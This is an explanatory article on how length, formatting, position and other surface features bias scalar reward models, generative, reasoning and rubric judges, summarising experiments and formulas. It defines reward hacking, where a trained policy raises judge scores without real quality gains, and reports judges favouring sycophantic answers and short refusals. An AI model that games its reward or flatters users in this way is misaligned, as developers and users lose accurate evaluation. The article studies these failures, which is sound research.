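# How biases differ between scalar reward models, generative judges, reasoning judges and rubric graders

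## How scalar, prompted, reasoning and rubric judges score a response

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to score what the first one writes. They use the scores to train another model or to compare finished ones. A scalar reward model is a judge that gives a response a single number, while a generative judge writes its verdict as text. A reasoning judge is a generative judge that works through the problem at length before giving its verdict, and a rubric grader checks a response against a list of written criteria. Features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its length, formatting or place in the prompt, can affect the scores of all these judges.

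Judges are needed for tasks that have no checkable answer. In mathematics and programming, a short script can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this method does not extend easily to work whose quality nobody can check directly, where a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the training signal. Human raters could not score responses fast enough, because the longest training runs in that paper had up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 responses per step, or more than a million scores.

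Training is a loop in which the policy (the model being trained) writes responses, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, except that developers must learn this environment from human preferences. Because the algorithm favors high scores, the policy can learn to produce any feature that raises them, even an irrelevant one. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

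A judge can work pointwise, scoring one response alone, or pairwise, choosing between two responses in the same prompt. The two formats can disagree even within one model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini in both formats. In pointwise mode, the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither gap was statistically significant. In pairwise mode, the models still picked winners, so a forced choice can turn a very weak preference into a verdict that looks firm. On many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed between repeated runs.

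### Surface bias and judgment error

Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. Response A is plain and correct: "No. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." Response B has a bold heading, three bullet points and a confident closing line, but it reasons that 4 divides 1900 and wrongly concludes that February 1900 had 29 days. A judge that picks B has made a mistake, which can have two quite different causes.

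Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, formally separate surface biases from judgment errors. Ideally, a verdict depends only on Q, the task-related quality of each response. In practice it may also depend on Z, irrelevant attributes such as tone, length or layout, and on C, the context around the responses. A surface bias exists when changing Z or C systematically shifts verdicts while Q stays fixed. A judgment error is a wrong estimate of Q, caused by missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because the response contains the false claim that 7 times 7 is 36. Earlier benchmarks classed such cases as "fallacy-oversight bias", but Zhou and colleagues object that this label confuses the limits of a judge's ability with its irrelevant preferences.

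In the leap-year case, a judge that doesn't know the century rule will pick B however it is presented, which is a judgment error. To test for surface bias, an experimenter would remove B's heading, bullets and confident tone while leaving its claims unchanged. If the judge picks A over this plain version but B over the polished one, it may have been swayed by the polish. Verdicts also vary by chance, so researchers look for a shift in one direction over many pairs. The two causes can also work together. When a judge has only a weak grasp of the century rule, a slight preference for B's formatting may decide the verdict.

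### The scalar reward model

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next token, and put a small linear layer (the "head") in its place. The network reads the prompt and the response and computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every token. The hidden state at the last token can draw on everything before it, so it serves as a summary of the whole text. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on rewarding culturally appropriate answers, writes out the formula for two reward models built on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models:

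r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last real token, w is a learned list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The head multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The score r has no upper or lower bound. Training changes the head and the network beneath it together.

A score of 1.7 means nothing by itself. It gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

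P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between scores matters, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The training data consist of pairs in which an annotator chose one response and rejected the other. For each pair the loss is

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

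Suppose response A is better than response B, but the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 1.7. A's score minus B's is −0.5, so the model puts the probability that A is better at 0.38. If this pair were in the training data with A as the chosen response, the loss would be 0.97, and training would push A's score up and B's down. If A were two points ahead, the loss would be 0.13.

This loss doesn't record why A was the better answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity: the label identifies which response won but not which of its qualities decided the matter, so the model relies on statistical patterns across similar pairs. The paper argues that without a reasoning step, a Bradley–Terry model tends to capture surface correlations with the label. If annotators mostly chose well-formatted responses, for whatever reason, a positive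 weight on any part of h that tracks formatting will lower the loss. In the example, the correct claim might add 0.8 to A's score and the polish might add 1.3 to B's, but the output shows only the two totals, which are half a point apart.

### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps its output layer and receives its task as a prompt containing instructions, the user's question and one or more responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a well-known example from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and give a short explanation followed by a marker for A, B or a tie. It also instructs the model not to be influenced by the responses' order or length or by the assistants' names, but the model may not follow these instructions.

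The verdict is a token, so the probability the model assigns to "A" can serve as a graded preference. Developers can prompt an existing model to judge or train one to do it. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to minimise −log π(A | s), where s is the full prompt with both responses, A is the correct label and π is the model's probability. The paper shows that when only two verdict tokens are in play, the probability of "A" equals σ(Z(A) − Z(B)), where Z(A) and Z(B) are the network's raw outputs for the two tokens. This is the same Bradley–Terry form that the scalar model uses, so any difference in bias between scalar and generative judges would have to come from the input, the training, or text that the judge writes before its verdict.

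Because both responses share one prompt, their order can matter. The *GRAM* method offsets this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.55 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second, a difference of 20 percentage points due to order alone. A single run with A first would pick A, but the average is 0.45, so the judge slightly favours B, the polished answer.

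In pointwise mode, a generative judge assigns a number. Liu and colleagues use whole scores from 0 to 9 and take the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability:

s = Σ x · p(x)

For response A, the judge might assign probability 0.3 to a score of 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.1 to 8, which gives an expected score of 6.8. For response B, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives 7.3. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so someone who read only the text output would record a tie.

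Such ties are common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that on RewardBench, a standard test set of preference pairs, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of the paper's 120 comparisons. The choice between them also affects how much bias an experiment can detect. In the leap-year example, the expected score shows a half-point pull towards B that does not appear in the most likely score.

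### The reasoning judge

A reasoning judge writes an extended trace before its verdict. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the judge first classify the question as either a reasoning task, which needs mathematics, code or multi-step inference, or open-ended chat. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares both responses with its solution. For chat, it writes criteria suited to the question, weights them, justifies its choices, and evaluates the responses against the criteria, quoting or summarizing the responses as it does so. In both cases, the trace ends with a verdict for response A or B.

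On the leap-year question, such a judge might divide 1900 by 400, get 4.75, conclude that the year was not a leap year, and pick A. B's polish plays no part in that calculation, but it could still affect the verdict in other ways. If the judge classifies the question as chat, it may write a criterion for clear presentation and weight it heavily. The judge may also start from a favourable impression of B and use the trace to justify it. And if the judge applies only the divide-by-four rule, its own solution will be wrong, which is still a judgment error despite the longer reasoning.

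Training a reasoning judge usually takes two stages. The first is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one. For *RM-R1*, a strong model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given pairs with known labels and wrote traces explaining why the preferred response was better. The smaller model then learned to reproduce each trace and label token by token. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own trace and verdict, and receives +1 if the verdict matches the known label and −1 if it does not. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. *RM-R1* added this stage because distilled models often overfit to patterns in their training traces.

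Liu and colleagues use the same two stages to train judges that give pointwise scores. They first train the judges to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. They then give the judges a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the larger model's. An exact match receives 1, a score three points off receives 0.89, and an invalid score receives −1. They report that the second stage mostly fixed formatting errors, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

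Neither of these rewards depends on the quality of the reasoning. A judge that reaches the correct label by praising the bullet points gets the same reward as one that works out the century rule. The judge is therefore trained to match the labels, as the scalar head is, and where a surface feature predicts the labels, reinforcement learning can strengthen the judge's habit of citing that feature.

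Reasoning also changes the probabilities a judge assigns to possible scores. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o write a brief explanation before scoring single responses from RewardBench, the spread of its score distribution shrank from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation had largely determined the score, so the expected score added little information beyond the most likely one.

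### The rubric grader

A rubric grader replaces one broad question about quality with several narrow ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge then marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ w · c / Σ w

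where c is the mark and w the weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which cover common or serious mistakes, have a weight of 0.9 and positive wording, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so that a response gains credit by avoiding the mistake.

A rubric for the leap-year question might contain four items:

- says that 1900 was not a leap year (essential, 1.0);
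- gives the rule for century years (important, 0.7);
- has a clear layout (optional, 0.3);
- avoids false statements about the calendar (pitfall, 0.9).

Response A meets every item except the layout and scores 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. Response B meets only the layout item and scores 0.3 / 2.9, or 0.10.

Other rubrics state the bad property directly and give it a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both cases:

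R = (Σ w · g over positive criteria + Σ |w| · (1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here g is 1 when the judge finds that the criterion holds. For the criterion "makes a false statement about the calendar", with a weight of −0.9, response A has g = 0 and receives the full 0.9, while response B has g = 1 and receives 0. The totals match those of the positively worded rubric, and the result always lies between 0 and 1.

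A rubric grader can also score each item on a scale. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) phrases each requirement as a yes/no question but has the judge answer with a number from 0 to 100. It averages 25 sampled answers to estimate the judge's expected score, then weights the items by importance. For requirements that a computer can verify exactly, such as a minimum count of some letter, a small program also checks the response. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This is a generative judge with a more detailed prompt, and it leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge. A reference-guided judge is similar, but its prompt contains a reference answer to compare the response with.

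Polish can raise a rubric score in three ways. First, the rubric may reward it explicitly, as the layout item does. Second, the judge may mark an item as met just because the response is on the right topic, which Mahmoud and colleagues observed. If the judge credits B's remark about dividing by 4 as "the rule for century years", B's score rises from 0.10 to 0.34. Third, the rubric may leave out what matters most. Without the first and last items, the same lenient judge would give B full marks and A only 0.7.

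### What the input format rules out

A pointwise scalar reward model cannot have position bias, whatever its training, because its input contains only one prompt and one response. Zhou and colleagues also treat two other tests as not applicable to scalar models, because both need a prompt that holds two responses. One test inserts a claim that most people favour one of the responses, and the other places a phrase suggesting second thoughts between them. An appeal to popular opinion inside the response itself would still be part of a scalar model's input, like any other text.

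Generative judges that score one response at a time also avoid the usual order effect, but the order of the scoring options can bias them instead. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a score from a list of described options is a multiple-choice question. They tested six open models with five-point rubrics and rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 26.4% of the time and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 29.3% of the time. The order of the criteria also shifted scores when one prompt covered several of them. The order of the options alone changed which candidate ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, so these effects are large enough to matter for training.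 A scalar head has no list of options, so it cannot show this bias either.

### Measuring bias

Most experiments judge the same pairs twice, once as they are and once with a biasing feature added, and count how many verdicts change. Two measures are common, and they answer different questions. The Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR) comes from JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, and gives the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. The robustness rate, which Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, use alongside accuracy, gives the share of all verdicts that stay the same. Take an invented judge and 100 pairs:

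| | Right with the feature | Wrong with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong without it** | 5 | 15 |

The judge was right on 80 pairs at first, and 12 of those verdicts became wrong, so the BSR is 12 / 80, or 15%. In total, 17 verdicts changed and 83 did not, so the robustness rate is 83%. A low BSR and a high robustness rate are both good, but the two don't necessarily add up to 100%. JudgeBiasBench's counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a real example. Of 3,777 correct verdicts, 384 became wrong, which is a BSR of 10.2%. Another 291 verdicts went from wrong to right, so 675 of 4,504 changed and the robustness rate works out to 85%.

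The robustness rate counts a corrected verdict as a failure. In one test by Wang, Lou and colleagues, attaching false authority to wrong answers changed 14% of GPT-4o's verdicts, giving it a robustness rate of 86%. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 80%, so practically every changed verdict was a correction. BSR avoids this problem by counting only verdicts that change from right to wrong. It also excludes pairs that the judge already got wrong, which helps keep judgment errors out of the measure of bias. Neither measure separates bias from chance. A judge that samples its text at random will change some verdicts on a second run, and repeating the unaltered test is the only way to measure how many.

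### The competing views

Researchers disagree about which kind of judge is least open to surface bias, and why. Wang, Gan and colleagues argue in *GRAM* that written verdicts help, because a judge that keeps its language output generalises better to unfamiliar responses than a scalar head does. Zhou and colleagues found that scalar models trained on larger and cleaner preference sets were much steadier, which supports the view that data matter most. Chen and colleagues argue that reasoning helps, because a judge that first solves the problem or sets out its criteria can look past surface features. Wang, Lou and colleagues counter that reasoning brings new biases, such as favouring phrases that only imitate careful thought. Gunjal and colleagues and the checklist paper argue that rubrics help, because narrow, explicit criteria leave less room for a general impression to decide the score.

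## The case that written verdicts are less biased than scalar scores

Two papers from 2024 introduced most of the arguments for training judges to answer in words. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check solutions to mathematics problems by answering the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They objected that a scalar reward model starts from a network built to write text but doesn't use that ability. Two months later, in *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to name the better of two responses. They objected that scalar models are accurate on data like their training data but generalise poorly to other data.

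A generative judge keeps the language model's output layer, so it can use the abilities the model already has with language, follow instructions about what to ignore, and assess the same response several times so that developers can average the results. If these abilities help it assess substance, it should depend less on length, layout and tone.

### Knowledge from pretraining

A new scalar head's output is meaningless until the head is trained on preference data. A generative judge's output layer already connects the network's hidden states to words such as "correct" and "better". The judge therefore has less to learn from preference data, so accidental patterns in that data should influence it less.

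Some evidence suggests that skill at writing answers carries over to judging them. When Zhang and colleagues added correct solutions to a judge's training data for it to imitate, its checking improved on every task they tried, although adding too many solutions made it worse. Wang and colleagues first trained their GRAM judge to write pairs of responses, without any preference labels, and then trained it on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. It reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a reward model that skipped the first stage. Accuracy was still 67.4% when they removed all summaries from the first stage.

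The verdict format does little by itself, however. Zhang and colleagues found that judges that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately were only comparable to scalar models or slightly better. In one of their examples, a solution prices two streaming services at $8 together, when the correct figure is $16. The scalar model scored this solution 0.999. The generative judge caught the error by working through the steps in writing, and scored the solution 0.0015.

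Mahan and colleagues found that an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's small open model, did barely better than guessing when it had to answer immediately, judging only 52% of pairs correctly on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a failed attempt to turn a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, into a judge that writes a critique and then a score. Its researchers succeeded only after they switched to a model that already reasoned before answering.

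### Telling the judge what to ignore

Developers can change a generative judge's behavior by editing its prompt. A scalar model takes no such instructions, so developers have to retrain it or correct its scores afterwards. *DynaCF* (2026), for example, describes a training method that rewrites the chosen responses without changing their meaning, checks how far the model's scores move, and gives less weight to the pairs where they move most. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two methods that need no training. One adds a warning about a specific bias to the prompt, and the other has the judge look for bias in its first verdict and then decide again.

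Instructions can work very well against a single known bias. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash would choose a worse answer because it had citations. The judges chose the worse answer up to 50.5% of the time, but never did so with the strongest instructions to ignore citations. They still scored at least 93% on pairs where correctness and citations favored different answers. But they also began to call ties between answers that differed moderately in quality, so the instructions removed the bias partly by making the judges less likely to pick a winner.

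Broader tests are less encouraging. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared debiasing strategies on five prompted models, using 400 examples from MT-Bench. Only five combinations of model and strategy produced statistically significant gains, which ranged from 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The models also had different biases, with three preferring longer answers, Claude preferring shorter ones, and GPT-4o close to neutral. Style had far more influence than order, but the standard MT-Bench prompt doesn't warn about style, and prompting only helps with biases the developer has already noticed.

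### Sampling and averaging

A scalar model gives the same response practically the same score every time, so repeated runs gain little, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) points out. A judge that writes an assessment first can reach a different verdict on each run. Zhang and colleagues had theirs write 32 assessments of each solution and averaged the probability of "Yes":

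score = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | assessment k), with K = 32

Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 runs, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 points on RewardBench. Voting doesn't help a judge that outputs only a verdict token, because developers can read its probabilities from a single run.

Averaging reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not a bias that pushes verdicts in the same direction each time. Suppose a judge picks a polished wrong answer in 70% of runs because of its formatting. A majority vote over 11 independent runs would pick it about 92% of the time, so voting makes the bias worse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for a majority vote to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95% probability. But the 50-run verdict comes from the same judge, so it may also be biased.

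Several copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of identical Qwen3 judges at 0.944 to 0.972. When n votes have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ at 0.95, 32 votes are worth about 1.05. The MiniMax models in the same paper had correlations of about 0.7, which would make 32 votes worth 1.4. Sampling is a real advantage of generative judges, but it mostly improves their consistency.

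### The GRAM comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge more directly. They trained both from the same 8-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, on the same 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They measured accuracy on 1,000 other pairs from that collection and on two unfamiliar test sets, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The figures below are for plain versions of each judge, without GRAM's extra training stage.

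| Accuracy (%) | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The scalar model did better on familiar data at both sizes, while the generative judge did better on unfamiliar data. With only 1,000 test pairs, chance could explain much of the scalar model's small lead on familiar data. The generative judge's lead of about six points on RewardBench is much harder to explain by chance.

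This pattern matters because learned shortcuts would produce it. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs in a training set but only 40% in a new one. Judge 1 recognises the better response on 60% of pairs and picks the longer one on the rest. It scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 88%, on familiar data, and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 76%, on the new set. Judge 2 recognises the better response on 65% of pairs and guesses on the rest, so it scores 82.5% on both, which is lower than Judge 1 on familiar data but higher on the new set.

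Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. They think the ranking loss gives such a strong signal that a capable network easily overfits the training pairs, while the harder task of handling instructions and two responses in one prompt forces the generative judge to learn something more general.

A similar pattern appeared when the judges picked the best of up to 244 responses to a prompt. The scalar models' choices scored well under a reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, but less well under one trained on preferences closer to the test prompts. But picking the best response is a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can erase the generative judge's advantage.

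Another of their baselines suggests that the form of the output may not be the main cause. They trained a scalar model with an additional text-writing loss, which helps it keep its language abilities. At 8B, this raised accuracy to 77.4% on RewardBench, closing more than half of the gap there, and to 79.7% on HHH-Alignment, closing most of the gap. At 3B, the same change lowered accuracy on both sets.

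The comparison is only indirect evidence about surface bias, because no test changed a feature such as length while keeping quality fixed. The generative judge may have made fewer judgment errors on unfamiliar questions for other reasons. A judge can also stay accurate by using a shortcut that works on both datasets. If longer responses won 70% of the time in the new set too, Judge 1 would keep its 88% accuracy and its bias would go unnoticed.

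Seeing both responses together may also have helped the generative judge, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Mahan and colleagues also tested PairRM, a scalar model that compares two responses directly, and trained all their judges from the same 8B Llama model. On UltraFeedback, PairRM, the ordinary scalar model and the verdict-only generative judge all scored about 73–74%, but on RewardBench the generative judge reached 78.9% and beat both scalar models. Separating bias from these other explanations requires tests on deliberately altered pairs, like those Zhou and colleagues ran on both kinds of judge.

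Mahan and colleagues also give an example of a written verdict that looks biased. A user asks for two ocean animals, and one response names two while the other names three. An untrained generative judge repeatedly praised the three-animal response for its detail and chose it, although that response ignored the request. After training on its own reasoning, the same model chose the two-animal response.

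### Implicit reward models and token-level cues

The main counter-argument is that using a language model's own output can make a judge more sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a type of judge that has neither a scalar head nor a written verdict. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to write it:

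r = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the trained model, π_ref is usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate judge, produces a model of this kind.

Razin and colleagues explain the implicit model's weakness by following a single training step. With a scalar head, the step raises the score of any response whose hidden state is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Hidden states reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too. In an implicit model, the step raises the probability of the exact tokens in the chosen response, which can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. For a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed hidden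 states, they prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that did not appear in its training responses.

A small experiment showed the effect clearly. The researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over answers that disagreed, then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely". The scalar models were right every time, and so were generative judges that answered "Yes" or "No". The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, so they nearly always preferred the answer that disagreed.

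The larger experiment used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | Scalar head | Yes/No verdict | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test responses | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
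| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |

The implicit models did worst on both the original and the reworded responses but best on mathematics and code, so sensitivity to wording didn't make them worse at everything. Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained one to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. It was right 99.3% of the time, although it could not produce a single correct route.

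These results are evidence against using the probability of a response as its score. The "Yes" or "No" judges handled rewording as well as the scalar models did, so the results do not show that written verdicts are more biased than scalar scores. But those judges also did no better than scalar models on mathematics and code, which weakens the claim that keeping the output layer is enough to improve generalisation. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the scalar model was more accurate on differently worded mathematics (98.8% against 91.8%), while the verdict judge was more accurate on chat and code (56.3% against 50.5%).

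Unlike GRAM's judges, Razin and colleagues' generative judges were given one response at a time, and they were trained on 2,000 pairs instead of 400,000. Either difference might explain why GRAM's advantage did not appear. Their experiments also included no judge that reasoned before its verdict, and they changed the wording and subject of responses without isolating the effects of length, formatting or tone.

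## The case that training data matter more than the type of judge

The GRAM experiments held the training data fixed and changed the form of the judge, but other researchers think the data matter more. They think a judge picks up most of its surface biases from the preferences in its training set, so a small scalar model with well-chosen pairs can match a much larger generative judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blame the weakness of open reward models on preference data that are narrow, machine-labelled or poorly checked. They also compared several reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-27B and found that every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original.

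### How an imbalance becomes a bias

In open preference datasets, the longer response is the chosen one in 56% to 63% of pairs, according to earlier research that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite in *Patterning in Practice*. A small calculation shows how a scalar model can turn such a mild imbalance into a strong preference. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model can see only whether a response contains a list, and adds a bonus b to the score if it does. If the response with the list wins a share p of the pairs in which only one response has a list, the average loss on those pairs is

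L = −p · log σ(b) − (1 − p) · log σ(−b)

This is smallest when σ(b) = p, which means b = ln(p / (1 − p)). With p at 0.655, the bonus is 0.64. The model then gives the list a 65.5% chance of winning, as in the data. But a verdict depends only on which score is higher, so the model picks the list every time when two responses are otherwise equal.

A real network uses many features at once, and the weight it gives each one depends on the others. But the loss rewards the network for favoring lists even if annotators don't care about them and the only reason is that careful answers contain more of them.

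### Five features and a human baseline

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). It used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw.

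GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer twice. The first rewrite strengthened the feature, and the second removed it again. Judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both responses. The rewrites could still differ in other ways. For vagueness, the prompts asked for wider coverage in one version and more depth in the other, so the content differed as well as the style.

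Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online raters judged the pairs for four features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because it required expertise. The human baseline is noisy. The agreement rate excludes ties and three-way splits, and counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. It was 71.9% for length and 85.7% for vagueness, which implies that votes were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 57% of the vagueness pairs.

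The paper reports two measures for each feature:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice differs from the human majority.

A judge's skew should match the human skew, which may be far from 50%, but matching it is not enough. If people and a judge each choose the flattering version half the time, but independently of each other, their skews are equal and miscalibration is still 50%.

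### Two different profiles

The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data, the predecessor of the V2 set. They came closest to people on structure, choosing the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreeing with the majority on about 15% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

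The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, which is close to an even split, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time, so the bias shows up only against the human baseline. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below the human one, but their choices differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs.

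The three prompted judges, which the paper calls LLM evaluators, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They deviated most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models shared the weakness on vagueness, but their other standout bias was jargon rather than sycophancy.

This comparison cannot show that the type of judge caused the difference, because the reward models and prompted judges also differed in size and training data, and only the prompted judges could answer "Tie". With 100 pairs per feature, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

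### Tracing the biases to the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward model's choice was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. These results are consistent with the models having amplified small imbalances in their data.

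The size of an imbalance did not predict the amount of miscalibration, though. Structure had a larger imbalance than jargon but far less miscalibration, because people liked structure too. Length, vagueness and sycophancy each had similar correlations with the training labels and with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. Simple counts in the labels therefore do not explain why the reward models preferred long and vague answers so much more often than people did.

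The researchers also fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected response to exaggerate a feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. New data can therefore reduce these biases, whatever originally caused them.

### Changing the data while keeping the model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed only how much each training pair counted, keeping the model, loss and texts the same. They measured the effect on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the richer style in Easy pairs, the wrong response has it in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

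The researchers first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 Skywork pairs. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard sets. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and trained it again using those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

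| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, while accuracy on matched styles barely changed, so the model relied less on style but was no better at judging substance. The same weights reduced bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the pairs themselves. But RM-Bench is not an independent test, because the researchers used it to calculate the weights. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell by 1.4 points.

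The results also varied by subject. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but in code it stayed at about 29%. On safety questions that deserve an answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correct response to these questions is usually a full answer and the wrong one is usually a short refusal, so a model that learns to penalize length will make more mistakes on them.

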